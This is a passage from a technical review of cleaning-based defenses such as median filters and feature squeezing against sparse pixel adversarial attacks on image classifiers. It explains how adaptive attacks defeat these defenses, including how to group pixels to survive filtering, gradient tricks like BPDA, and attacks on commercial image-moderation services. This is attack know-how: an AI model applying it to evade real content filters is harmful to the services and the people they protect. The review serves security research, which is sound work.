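# Input purification defenses against sparse pixel attacks, and how adaptive attacks break them

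## Sparse pixel attacks and the idea of cleaning the input

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes a picture's pixel values and returns a label such as "cat" or "airplane". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier returns a wrong label, although a person would still recognize what the picture shows. A sparse pixel attack makes such a picture by changing a small number of pixels, often drastically, and leaving the rest unchanged. The result looks speckled, like an image from a faulty sensor, and engineers have long had filters for removing speckle. A natural defense is therefore to clean the picture before classifying it. Researchers have built such cleaners from median filters, inpainting, compression and trained neural networks. How well a cleaner works depends heavily on whether the attacker took it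 into account.

### Counting pixels

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) gives the usual definitions of targeted and untargeted attacks. In a targeted attack, given an image x and a wrong label t, the attacker looks for an image x′ close to x that the classifier labels t. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, which makes the task easier.

"Close" needs a measure. Write δ = x′ − x for the change, with every color value on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the literature then uses one of these:

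- L0, the number of entries of δ that are not zero
- L2, the Euclidean length of δ, that is, the square root of the sum of the squared entries
- L∞, the largest absolute value of any entry of δ

A sparse perturbation has a small L0 but can have a large L2 and L∞. Changing one pixel of a grayscale image from black to white makes all three equal 1, while brightening every pixel of a 32×32 grayscale image by 0.01 gives an L0 of 1,024, an L2 of 0.32 and an L∞ of only 0.01. An attacker with an L0 budget of 20 pixels can set those pixels to any value, which a tight L∞ limit forbids, while an attacker under an L∞ limit can change the whole image, which the L0 budget forbids. A defense can therefore stop one of these attackers but not the other, and breaking it under an L∞ limit does not by itself prove that changing 20 pixels would have been enough.

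Papers also count changes to color images differently, so two attackers with the same stated budget may have quite different power. Each color pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of the three differs, because they see little sense in a measure that lets an attacker alter one color plane but not another, though they relax this when comparing their attack with others that count differently. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) instead reports L0 attacks that perturb each color channel separately. A 32×32 color image has 1,024 pixels and 3,072 color values. A budget of 30 pixels lets an attacker change up to 90 values, while a budget of 30 values is enough to change one color in 30 pixels or all three colors in ten. When the budget is a percentage, counting values can instead let the attacker reach more pixels. A budget of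 2% of the pixels covers about 20 pixels, but 2% of the values is 61 values, which can be spread across 6% of the pixels.

### How attackers choose the pixels

The Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, or JSMA, starts with an unmodified image and builds up a perturbation in steps. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) based it on the network's Jacobian matrix, which contains the derivative of each class output with respect to each input value. For each pixel, let a be the derivative of the target class's output and b the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. As the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) explains, the attack excludes the pixel if a is negative or b is positive, because raising the pixel's value would lower the target class's output or raise the sum of the others. Otherwise the pixel scores a·|b|. The attacker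 changes the highest-scoring pixels by a large amount, recomputes the derivatives, and repeats this until the network outputs the target label or the perturbation budget runs out. Against LeNet, an early network for reading handwritten digits, the attack succeeded 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the input on average, or about 32 of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit. The attacker needs the network's architecture and weights but not its training data.

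Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack works in the opposite direction, starting with a large perturbation and reducing it. The number of changed pixels is always a whole number, so it has no useful gradient for an optimizer to follow. The attacker therefore uses an L2 attack, which looks for the change of smallest Euclidean length that produces the wrong label. At first every pixel may change. The attacker then finds the pixels that contributed least, restores their original values, excludes them from further changes, and repeats the L2 attack on the remaining pixels. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the attacker stops when the restricted L2 attack fails and keeps the last successful image. Like JSMA, this is a greedy search, so a smaller set of pixels might also have worked, and the pixel counts it yields are upper bounds on what an attacker needs.

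Jiawei Su and colleagues introduced the one-pixel attack in 2017. It uses no gradients, so the attacker only has to submit images and read the classifier's output scores. Each candidate solution specifies a pixel position and the change to make there. A method called differential evolution keeps a population of candidates, combines them into new ones, and retains those that most reduce the score for the correct class. In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) ran the attack with its original settings on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32×32 color pictures in ten classes. It succeeded on 1,638 images (33%) against a ResNet, a deep and fairly accurate network, and on 2,934 (59%) against LeNet.

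In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) measured the typical sizes of attacks with a larger budget, using 100 correctly classified images per dataset. The figures below are for CIFAR-10, where the target was the next class in the list. All four attacks succeeded on every image.

| Attack | Pixels changed | Largest change to one value | Euclidean size of the change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
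| Carlini-Wagner L∞ | 99.0% | 0.012 | 0.446 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 76.8% | 0.034 | 0.288 |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 1.9% | 0.650 | 2.103 |
| JSMA | 7.9% | 0.896 | 4.954 |

When the target was the class the network considered least likely, the two sparse attacks had to change somewhat more pixels. Carlini-Wagner L0 changed 2.4% of them (roughly 20 to 25 of 1,024) and JSMA changed 9.8% (roughly 80 to 100). Carlini-Wagner L0 took about six minutes per image, while JSMA took eight seconds, but it left the network 98% confident in the wrong label, compared with 43% for JSMA. Xu and colleagues had tuned the attacks for high confidence, so an attacker who only needed a misclassification could presumably change fewer pixels.

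Attacks on larger images need to change a smaller share of the pixels. On 224×224 ImageNet photographs, the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack changed 0.3 to 0.5% of the pixels, which is still about 150 to 250 pixels. There are no JSMA figures for ImageNet because the attack ran out of memory on a machine with 64 GB.

### Cleaning before classifying

A purifier is a function T that the defender applies to the input x before the classifier F, so the system computes F(T(x)) instead of F(x). The classifier can stay unchanged, so this approach takes less compute than retraining on adversarial examples.

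Xu and colleagues require T to reverse the effect of the attack on an attacked image and to leave the classifier's prediction mostly unchanged on a clean one. Either requirement is trivial to meet alone. If T returns every image unchanged, it preserves clean accuracy but doesn't remove the attack. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood, would remove any sparse attack if the neighborhood were as large as the image, but it would also turn the whole image a single color. Real purifiers fall between these extremes, so accuracy under attack is hard to interpret without clean accuracy.

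Cleaning the input was especially attractive against sparse attacks because, as Xu and colleagues point out, these attacks resemble salt-and-pepper noise. An attacker who can change only a few pixels gets the most effect by changing each one a lot, which produces something like the scattered black and white dots that a median filter removes while keeping edges sharp. When Xu and colleagues tested a median filter against attackers who did not know about it, the filter restored most of the correct labels.

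An attacked image looks like a noisy one, but noise falls at random, while an attacker chooses which pixels to change. Vargas and Su tested how much the position matters by taking each successful one-pixel attack and applying the same change at a random position. It still worked for only 3.1% of those images on the ResNet and 4.9% on LeNet. When they moved the change to one of the eight adjacent pixels, it worked for 31.3% and 33.1%. So the position matters a great deal, but the attacker has some freedom within a small region. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* reports that three CIFAR-10 networks kept accuracies between 15.4% and 63.1% after random swaps of 26% of the pixels. By contrast, the Carlini-Wagner attack reduced the accuracy of Xu and colleagues' network to zero by changing about 2%. The networks differ, so the comparison shows only the order of magnitude.

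An attacker also chooses how the pixels are arranged, and filters designed for random noise are most vulnerable to this. Controlling the output of a 3×3 median filter at one point requires controlling five of the nine pixels in the window. If noise hits 2% of pixels independently, the chance that it hits at least five in a given window is about 4 in 10 million, but an attacker with 20 pixels can place five in each of four separate windows. The attacker also chooses the pixel values, which need not be pure black or white. The average largest change in the Carlini-Wagner L0 images was 0.65, well short of the full range. Good average performance on random noise therefore doesn't show that a filter is secure against the worst arrangement an attacker can find.

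### What the attacker knows

Papers on purifiers classify attackers by their access to the system and by whether they account for the purifier, two distinctions that are easy to confuse. A white-box attacker knows the system's internals, including the weights, and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs. (Papernot and colleagues distinguish more levels of access, down to an attacker who can collect input-output pairs but cannot choose the inputs.) A static, or oblivious, attacker computes the attack against F alone and hopes it survives T. An adaptive attacker designs the attack against F(T(x)).

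Whether an attack is white-box and whether it is adaptive are separate questions, so the term "white-box" in a paper's title or abstract doesn't establish that the attack accounted for the defense. In their main experiments, Xu and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the classifier but no knowledge of the filter in front of it, which makes the attack white-box and static. The one-pixel attack can be black-box and adaptive. If its queries go to the deployed system, every score has already passed through the purifier, so the search adapts to the purifier even if the attacker doesn't know it exists. If the queries go to the bare classifier, the same algorithm is static.

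Taking T into account can be very easy. Xu and colleagues describe a purifier that rounds every gray value to black or white at a cutoff of 0.5. An attacker can submit an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51, which looks uniformly gray to a person but becomes any black-and-white picture the attacker chooses after rounding. They therefore advise against using such a filter alone, and propose comparing the predictions with and without it and rejecting the input if they disagree. When T is differentiable, the attacker can often just run an existing attack on the combined function. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) reports that the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack, run through one such preprocessor, needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, compared with 15 for an undefended model. Purifiers with missing or random gradients are harder to attack, but attackers have standard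 techniques for them, chiefly backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) and expectation over transformation (EOT).

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, say that security against static attackers is not useful. Carlini had helped define the oblivious attacker in earlier work with Wagner to show that some defenses fail even against an extremely weak opponent, not to set a standard for defenses to aim for. Many published schemes already meet that standard, so meeting it again is no advance. Any serious attacker would also consider that a defense might be in place and try to get around it. In their view, moving to the black-box setting doesn't help either, since a black-box attacker may know which defense is running and lack only its exact parameters. The two purifiers they examined both fell to 0% accuracy once the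 attack took them into account, though this was under an L∞ limit of 4/255 and not a pixel budget.

Static attacks are still worth running first. They are quick to run, the code exists, and a purifier that fails them needs no further study. Carlini and Wagner recommended their own attacks as ones designers should "at least check" before placing any faith in a new defense. But passing these tests shows only that a defense stops the particular attacks tried. Carlini and Wagner's main example was defensive distillation, a training method whose designers had argued for its security chiefly under L0. It cut the success rate of the attacks then available from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner's new attacks, including the L0 version, succeeded against it on every image.

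*A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (Morshed, Islam and colleagues, 2026), which covers 32 studies published since 2017, suggests that researchers still tend to stop at static tests. The purifiers it lists include a 2019 denoiser that repairs selected patches, with a 98.6% success rate against one-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10, and a 2021 image-recovery method that restored 98.7% accuracy. The list also includes JPEG compression from 2023 and, most recently, a 2024 autoencoder for children's chest X-rays. The tests used one-pixel and few-pixel attacks, along with gradient attacks such as FGSM and PGD, which may change every pixel and so do not measure resistance to sparse changes.

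The review compares defenses by method, dataset, strengths, limitations and main result. It does not state what the attacker knew, and it reports no tests of attacks designed to get past the purifier, though the individual papers may include them. The review therefore does not establish whether the 98.6% result reflects a secure system or an uninformed attacker.

Morshed and colleagues nevertheless conclude that simple preprocessing can neutralize one-pixel perturbations, and that these may pose little threat on their own to systems that use it. This could well be right even against an adaptive attacker, at least for a 3×3 median filter, because changing one of the nine values in the window moves the median by at most one place in the sorted order. The conclusion does not follow for attacks that change 20 pixels. The review recommends that future defenses selectively restore individual pixels,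 particularly in medical imaging, where altering the rest of the image is a serious drawback. It lists modeling attackers who adapt to the defense as a separate item of future work.

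## Median filtering

A median filter needs no training, and its main parameter is the window size. The filter replaces each pixel with the median of the values in the window around it, so a reader can work out by hand how it changes a sparse perturbation and where an attacker should place the perturbed pixels so that they survive.

### What happens to an altered pixel

A 3×3 median filter outputs the fifth smallest of the nine values in each window of a grayscale image. If an attacker changes m of those values, where m is at most 4, the output stays between the (5−m)th and (5+m)th smallest values of the clean window, whatever new values the attacker picks.

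The lower limit holds because at least 5+m of the nine clean values are as large as the (5−m)th, and the attacker can lower only m of them. At least five values therefore stay at or above that level, and so does the median. The same count from the other end gives the upper limit. An attacker can reach either limit. For example, raising the m smallest values to white moves the output to exactly the (5+m)th clean value. With five altered pixels, neither limit holds, because the attacker can set all five to the same value, which is then the median.

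How well a median filter protects an image depends on the image's content. In a flat area, such as clear sky, all nine values in the window are nearly the same, so the filter removes up to four altered pixels. Where the window straddles an edge, values next to each other in sorted order can be far apart. Suppose the nine values, on a scale from 0 to 255, are 10, 11, 12, 12, 13, 198, 199, 200 and 201. The median is 13. If the attacker raises one of the 12s to 255, the sorted values become 10, 11, 12, 13, 198, 199, 200, 201 and 255, and the median rises by 185 levels to 198.

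This works because the window had five dark pixels and four bright ones, so changing one dark pixel to bright reversed the majority. Windows this evenly split occur where an edge turns a corner or steps from one row to the next. Beside a straight vertical edge, the split is six to three, so the attacker has to change two pixels. In the example, the output of 198 is a value that was already in the window. With four or fewer altered pixels per window, an attacker can shift edges and rearrange texture but can't put a white dot into a gray area.

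Each pixel belongs to nine windows, so one altered pixel can change up to nine outputs, each by at most one rank. Twenty scattered pixels can affect 180 of the 1,024 outputs in a CIFAR-10 image. The filter therefore turns a few large changes into a larger number of mostly small ones, and a classifier may be sensitive to those too. For this reason the rank limit is not a certificate. It bounds the filtered pixel values, and a proof about the label would also need a bound on what the classifier does with them. (Some later defenses trim extreme values inside the network instead, where proofs are possible.)

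An attacker who knows about the filter can do better by grouping the altered pixels. In a solid 4×5 block of one color, a pixel on the side has six altered values in its 3×3 window and an interior pixel has nine, so both keep the attacker's color. Only the four corner pixels, with four altered values each, return to the range of the clean image, so the attacker still controls 16 of the 20 pixels after filtering. A straight line one pixel wide works less well because it fills only three places in any window and disappears on a flat background.

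Median filtering protects the border of an image less well than the interior. A window centered on a border pixel extends past the edge, and Xu and colleagues fill the missing places by mirroring the image. If the mirroring repeats the outermost row and column, the corner pixel fills four of the nine places in its own window. An attacker who changes that pixel and any one neighbor then controls at least five places, which is enough to set the median.

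The best-known results come from a smaller, 2×2 filter. Four values have no single middle one, so Xu and colleagues take the larger of the middle two, which is the second largest value in the window. An isolated bright pixel still vanishes in a flat area, but two bright pixels in the same window make the output bright. Dark pixels are less effective because forcing a dark output takes three of them. A white line one pixel wide fills two of the four places in a window, so the 2×2 filter widens it to two pixels, while a 3×3 filter would erase it.

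### Accuracy against attackers who ignore the filter

Xu and colleagues tested the filters against the static attacks described earlier. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 images that the system classified correctly under the sparse attacks, by target class (the next class in the list or the least likely class). The last column gives the percentage for unattacked images.

| Purifier | Carlini-Wagner L0, next | Carlini-Wagner L0, least likely | JSMA, next | JSMA, least likely | Clean |
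| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.84 |
| Rounding to 5 bits per color | 0 | 0 | 21 | 17 | 94.55 |
| Rounding to 4 bits per color | 7 | 10 | 23 | 20 | 93.11 |
| Non-local means | 11 | 11 | 44 | 32 | 91.18 |
| 2×2 median | 88 | 85 | 84 | 76 | 89.29 |

The median filter reduced clean accuracy from 94.84% to 89.29%, so at most 94% of the images that the classifier originally got right could still be right after filtering. Given that limit, 85 to 88% on the Carlini-Wagner attack is a strong result, with little room for improvement. But the filter also roughly doubled the error rate on ordinary images, from 5.2% to 10.7%, and a defender has to accept those extra errors even when nobody attacks.

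Rounding the colors to fewer levels, which Xu and colleagues call bit-depth reduction, fails here because it changes values too little to undo the attack. With 4 bits per color there are 16 levels, and rounding moves a value by at most 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the sparse attacks changed their pixels by as much as 0.65 to 0.90 on average. On ImageNet, 4-bit rounding did better than this explanation suggests, restoring 38% and 67% of labels on the two Carlini-Wagner L0 attacks, but the 2×2 median filter restored 85% on both. Non-local means, which averages similar patches from a wider area, also did poorly against sparse changes on CIFAR-10, although it worked about as well as the median filter on the Carlini-Wagner L2 and L∞ attacks.

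The best window size differed by dataset. On MNIST, the 3×3 filter restored 67% and 59% of labels on the Carlini-Wagner L0 attacks, compared with 39% and 36% for the 2×2 filter, but lowered clean accuracy by half a percentage point. Part of the reason may be that these attacks changed 4.7 to 6.0% of the pixels on MNIST but only 1.9 to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, so altered pixels more often shared a window, and two bright ones are enough to get through the 2×2 filter. On ImageNet, the 3×3 filter restored 81% and 79% of labels, slightly less than the 2×2 filter, and reduced clean accuracy from 69.7% to 62.1%, compared with 65.4% for the 2×2 filter.

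Median filtering had similar results against other sparse attacks. *Adversarial Scratches* (2022) drew three curves on ImageNet pictures, changing at most 133 pixels, and fooled the classifier on 97.9% of 1,000 images. A 3×3 median filter on each color channel then recovered 77.1% of the labels but lowered clean accuracy by 3.7%. It did better than JPEG compression, which left most of each scratch visible. *Zeroth-Order Regularized Optimization (ZORO)* (2020) introduced a black-box attack that searches for sparse changes, then filtered the attacked images "out of curiosity". The filter undid many of the attacks and again reduced accuracy on clean images. Median filtering was already standard enough by 2018 that *Exploiting the Inherent Limitation of L0 Adversarial Examples* (2018) compared inpainting with it.

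The results are less consistent for attacks that change every pixel. Against DeepFool, an L2 attack, Xu and colleagues reached 83% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the 2×2 filter. But *A Comprehensive Review of Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning* (2024) reports that median filtering restored the original prediction for only 9% of DeepFool images, and for 35.7% of images across all the attacks it tried. Findings on clean accuracy also vary. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) includes an entry that combined a median filter with several adversarially trained networks, and the entrant observed no harm to clean accuracy. The effect on clean accuracy evidently depends on the classifier as well as the filter.

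### Optimizing through the filter

None of these attackers had the filter in view when choosing pixels. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, gave the attacker that knowledge. They took the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack and made the median filter part of the network under attack. The optimizer then looks for an image x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c · J(F(T(x′)), y)

The first term is the squared Euclidean size of the change. J is a penalty that falls as the classifier moves toward a wrong answer, y is the true or target label, and the constant c balances the two terms. T is the filter, which is the only new element.

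The attack can compute gradients through a median filter directly, because the filter copies one of its input values to the output. The derivative of the output is 1 with respect to the pixel that is currently the median and 0 with respect to the others. As the optimizer changes the image, different pixels become the median and receive the gradient. Rounding is harder to attack because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. He and colleagues therefore ran the optimizer on the network without rounding, from several random starting points, and checked along the way whether the rounded image also fooled the classifier.

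They used up to 100 test images per dataset, leaving out those the classifier already got wrong. The attack succeeded on every image for every median filter they tried. The table gives the average Euclidean distance between the original and the attacked image.

| Purifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| 2×2 median | 1.57 | 0.205 |
| 3×3 median | 1.29 | not given |
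| 5×5 median | 0.612 | not given |
| Rounding to 3 bits | 1.43 | 0.945 |
| Rounding to 1 bit | 3.86 | not given |

On CIFAR-10, the filter that had restored up to 88% of labels against uninformed attackers didn't increase the necessary distance. On MNIST, the 2×2 filter increased it by 14%, the 3×3 filter reduced it slightly, and the 5×5 filter reduced it by more than half, probably because handwritten strokes are only a few pixels wide. A 5×5 filter keeps a white pixel only if at least 13 of the 25 pixels in its window are white, so it erodes the strokes and leaves a digit that a smaller change can cause to be misclassified.

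The ranking of the purifiers also reversed. The median filter was the best against static sparse attacks, and rounding was nearly useless. Against the adaptive L2 attack, rounding to 3 bits forced the attacker to make a perturbation more than four times as large on CIFAR-10, while the median filter made no difference.

The change of measure explains much of this. An L2 attacker can add the same small amount to every value in a window, which raises the median by exactly that amount. The rank limit offers no protection because all nine values have changed. A distance of 0.205 spread evenly over the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image comes to 0.0037 per value, about one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. A sparse attacker can't spread the change but can make each change much larger. The Carlini-Wagner L0 images of Xu et al. had an average distance of 2.1, ten times as much. The attack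 by He et al. shows that a median filter does not secure a classifier in general, but they measured Euclidean distance and gave no pixel counts, so it doesn't show how many pixels a sparse attacker would need.

### The combined detector

Feature squeezing, the full proposal of Xu and colleagues, is the detector mentioned earlier that compares predictions with and without filtering. For each filtered copy of the image, it adds up the absolute differences between the two lists of class probabilities, giving a score between 0 and 2. It rejects the image if the highest score over all the filters exceeds a threshold, chosen so that no more than about 5% of clean training images are rejected. A filter in this system only has to change the prediction more on attacked images than on clean ones, even if it doesn't restore the right label.

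For CIFAR-10, the best combination was 5-bit rounding, a 2×2 median filter and non-local means. It detected 98% and 100% of the successful Carlini-Wagner L0 images and 84% and 88% of the successful JSMA images. The median filter alone achieved the same rates on all four attacks. The window size also mattered here. A 3×3 filter changed the predictions on some clean images so much that the detection threshold had to be 1.94 out of 2, and at that threshold it detected only 4% and 8% of the JSMA images.

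He et al. attacked an earlier version of this detector, which combined rounding with a 2×2 median filter. They optimized against two copies of the classifier, one receiving the original image and the other the median-filtered image, and kept only results that also evaded the full detector, including rounding. They again succeeded on every image. On MNIST the average distance was 4.76, 23% more than for rounding alone. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.601, and the attacked images were less suspicious on average than the clean ones, with a mean detector score of 0.168 compared with 0.225.

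The CIFAR-10 figures also show that the distances in these experiments are upper bounds on what an attacker needs. An image that gets past the combined detector must nearly always fool the classifier after rounding too, so beating the combination can't really be easier than beating rounding alone. Yet the attack on rounding alone needed a larger distance, 0.945, so it evidently missed closer adversarial examples.

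Xu and colleagues replied in the published version of their paper by running the adaptive attack against their own MNIST classifier and their final detector, whose threshold was 0.0029 instead of the 0.3076 that the attackers had faced. The success rate fell from 100% to 68% for untargeted attacks and was 44% and 24% for the two targeted ones. The attack took about 20 seconds per image, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary L2 attack. Making the rounding cutoff random reduced the success rates to 17%, 16% and 8%, but an attacker who optimized against three cutoffs together raised them to 47%, 35% and 29%.

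They also objected that the attack could change any pixel by any amount, and often produced images that a person would find unrecognizable or suspicious. When they limited each change to 0.3, the success rate was 1% for untargeted attacks and zero for targeted ones. That limit is reasonable for an L∞ attacker, but sparse attacks may by definition change a pixel completely, so the result isn't evidence that the detector stops them. The Carlini-Wagner L0 and JSMA images in their own MNIST tests also exceeded the limit, with largest changes of 0.996 and 1.0. The adaptive images weren't unusually distorted by Euclidean distance either. Their average distance ranged from 2.80 to 4.67, compared with 4.54 to 5.11 for the Carlini-Wagner L0 images.

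The reply covers only MNIST, because the researchers had no suitable implementation of non-local means for the color datasets. It therefore does not rebut the CIFAR-10 result of He and colleagues. It also provides little evidence about the median filter itself, since the rounding step caused much of the attacker's difficulty and was the part the defenders randomized.

Attackers may not need to know about the detector to evade it. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) used existing attacks without adapting them, but raised the margin by which the wrong class must lead the others in the network's raw scores. With a margin of 10, which Xu and colleagues had used, untargeted Carlini-Wagner L2 images got past the CIFAR-10 detector 32% of the time. With a margin of 70, all of them did, at an average distance of 2.8. On MNIST, the rate rose from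 0% at a margin of 10 to 87% at 40. EAD, an attack that also penalizes the sum of the absolute changes and so favors fewer changed pixels, did better at moderate margins. At a margin of 20, it got past the MNIST detector 80% of the time, compared with 15% for Carlini-Wagner L2. Sharma and Chen report three measures of distance, but not the number of pixels changed.

### Attacks that count pixels

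A limited literature search found no white-box attack that optimizes through a median filter under a pixel budget. The number of pixels an informed attacker needs to defeat a 2×2 or 3×3 filter is therefore still an open question. The lack of a published attack is weak evidence of security, since researchers may have had little reason to look for one after the L2 result.

The components for such an attack exist. The Carlini-Wagner L0 attack is built from repeated L2 attacks, and He and colleagues showed that the L2 attack works through the filter. The difficulty is choosing which pixels to alter. Existing sparse attacks mostly evaluate pixels one at a time, which works poorly against a 3×3 filter. In a flat area, the filter's output doesn't change until five pixels in a window have been altered, so JSMA would calculate almost no benefit from altering the first. An attack that starts with a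 large perturbation and restores pixels has the opposite problem, because restoring one pixel in a group of five cancels the effect of the other four.

Choosing whole blocks avoids this problem, and some evidence suggests that blocks can be just as effective as scattered pixels. In *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack*, Kuvshinova, Tsymboi and Oseledets (2024) computed a single perturbation to add to any ImageNet picture, limited to 5% of the pixels, and varied whether those pixels were scattered or in square patches. On the ResNet101 network, scattered pixels changed the predicted label for 89.9% of test images, 4×4 patches for 94.6% and 8×8 patches for 83.5%. A 3×3 filter cannot restore the four inner pixels of a 4×4 patch, because their windows contain no clean values. However, these rates are for networks without a filter, and 5% is about 2,500 pixels, at least ten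 times as many as the Carlini-Wagner L0 attack used. Grouping also reduced the success rate much more on a vision transformer, from 52.5% with scattered pixels to 15.4% with 4×4 patches.

The closest thing to a direct test comes from black-box attacks on commercial services. Li, Ji and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors*, studied tools from Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Baidu and Alibaba that flag pornographic, violent or political images. To test whether filtering would help, they applied a median filter themselves before each upload, so two of their attacks searched with the filter in place.

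One of these attacks, a local search, tries 50 pixels on the subject of the picture one at a time, alters the ten that reduce the score most, and repeats. The median filter stopped this attack because changing a single pixel no longer visibly changed the score. The other attack first paints over the entire subject in the average background color, then restores as many pixels as it can while the service still gives the wrong answer. The filter reduced its success rate by only about 10%, which Li and colleagues attribute to the initial perturbation being too large for the filter to remove.

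This fits well with how the filter works, since it removes scattered trial pixels but leaves a solid region intact. It does not establish how large a pixel budget an attack needs. The success criterion for the second attack was loose, requiring only that it restore more than 80% of the pixels. Li and colleagues note that attacks needed larger perturbations with a filter in place, but they do not say how many more pixels that meant.

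### Random noise and untargeted damage

The filter still works very well against random noise. Suppose salt-and-pepper noise turns a share of a gray image's pixels black or white with equal probability. At 10% noise, about 7 in 100,000 outputs of a 3×3 filter are still black or white. At 30% noise it is about 1 in 100, and at 50% about 1 in 10. The filter also benefits because black and white pixels partly cancel each other out, so an attacker would make them all the same color.

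Li and colleagues also used salt-and-pepper noise as an attack, raising its density until the service gave the wrong answer. Without a filter, the attack always succeeded. With a median filter, its success rate fell to between 7% and 46% on Amazon's and Alibaba's services, depending on the type of image. The rate stayed at 100% on Microsoft's Azure and at 90 to 100% on Baidu. On Google, it was 100% for pornographic images and 61% for violent ones. Some of the difference between services may arise because the attacker could keep adding noise. In the images that succeeded on Azure, Baidu and Google behind a Gaussian filter, which blurs by averaging, the noise was almost twice as dense as without a filter.

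The filter was more reliable against their "single-pixel" attack, which despite its name altered up to 2,000 pixels on the image's subject without searching for the most effective ones. It reduced the attack's success rate to below 5% for pornographic images and by about half for violent and political ones. These figures describe the services as they were in 2019, and the researchers applied the filter themselves, outside the services. They doubted that a provider could use one filter for everything, because the Gaussian filter worked better on Gaussian noise, the median filter on isolated pixels, and both reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

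## Hidden gradients and how attacks get past them

He and colleagues could run an existing attack through a median filter because the filter has usable gradients almost everywhere. Many other purifiers contain a step with no useful gradient, such as a random choice or a yes-or-no decision about whether a pixel looks suspicious. Gradient attacks on these purifiers often fail, and designers may take the failure as evidence of security even though changes that would fool the system still exist.

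Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this problem and sorted it by cause:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because the defense contains a non-differentiable operation or is numerically unstable.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run, because the defense makes random choices. The gradient for one draw can be a poor guide to the others.
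- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long chains of computation, such as a purifier that runs a network many times and feeds each output back in. Backpropagation multiplies the derivatives along the chain, so the result can shrink to almost nothing or grow out of control.

"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defenses from the 2018 ICLR conference whose designers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially, within the perturbation limits the designers had chosen. Those were L2 and L∞ limits, so the results show that the techniques work against purifiers, but not how many pixels a sparse attacker would need to change.

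### Hard masks and random swaps

A purifier might replace a pixel with the median of its neighbors whenever the two differ by more than a threshold. If the difference is below the threshold, the pixel passes through unchanged and the derivative of the output with respect to it is 1. If the difference is above the threshold, the output depends only on the neighbors, so that derivative is 0. The attacker needs to know how much to reduce the change so that the pixel gets through, but the gradient contains no information about this because the purifier switches abruptly between the two cases at the threshold.

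Random pixel swaps hinder gradient attacks in a different way, because each draw copies different pixels. A single draw has a derivative, as the median filter does, since a swap just copies a pixel to another place. But an attacker who follows the gradient of that draw tailors the image to swaps that will probably never happen again.

### Using a substitute on the backward pass

Backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA, deals with the missing derivative. The attacker keeps the real purifier T for computing the output and uses a smooth substitute G only for computing the gradient:

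1. Run the current image x′ through the real purifier and then through the classifier.
2. Backpropagate through the classifier to get the gradient of the attacker's objective with respect to the purified image T(x′).
3. Multiply this by the derivative of G instead of the derivative of T. If G is the identity, G(x) = x, the gradient passes back unchanged.
4. Move x′ a small step in the resulting direction, bring it back within the budget, and repeat.

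A one-pixel example shows why it helps to substitute the identity function for the purifier when computing gradients. Suppose the purifier rounds a gray value v to the nearest third, t(v) = round(3v)/3, and the attacker wants to increase the score 2t(v). At v = 0.40, the purifier returns 1/3 and the score is 0.67. The true gradient is 0 because a slightly larger or smaller v rounds to the same value. With the identity as a substitute, the gradient is 2, so the attacker raises v. At v = 0.55, the purifier returns 2/3 and the score rises to 1.33.

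A step to 0.49 would not have changed the rounded value. The attacker has to store the unrounded value between steps so that small steps add up. At 0.03 per step, the fourth step crosses the rounding boundary at 0.5.

Athalye and colleagues justify the identity substitute by noting that a purifier should return something close to its input, so T(x) ≈ x, and its derivative should be roughly that of the identity. Each step is slightly wrong, so the attack usually needs more iterations, but the errors tend to average out. The attack works much better when the forward pass runs the real purifier. When they used the substitute in both directions, the attack failed completely against one defense and was many times less effective against another.

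The second of these, thermometer encoding, turns each color value into a row of ones and zeros, with more ones for a higher value. Its designers' own attack on these discrete inputs left a CIFAR-10 network with the encoding but no adversarial training at 50% accuracy under an L∞ limit of 0.031. BPDA, using a ramp as the substitute for each jump, reduced that to 0%. The designers also trained a network on examples generated by their weaker attack and reported 80% accuracy. BPDA reduced this to 30%, lower than for a network with standard adversarial training and no encoding.

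The identity substitute assumes that T(x) ≈ x. With a purifier for sparse attacks, this may hold over most of the image, but a successful purifier violates it at exactly the pixels that the attacker has altered. In the earlier example of the thresholded purifier, the neighbors are at 0.5, the threshold is 0.3 and the score is twice the output. An altered pixel at 0.9 differs from its neighbors by 0.4, so the purifier replaces it with 0.5 and the score is 1.0. The identity substitute gives a gradient of 2, so the attack raises the pixel toward 1.0, where the purifier still replaces it. Lowering the pixel to 0.8 would raise the score to 1.6, because the purifier leaves the pixel unchanged there.

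A better substitute makes the decision gradual:

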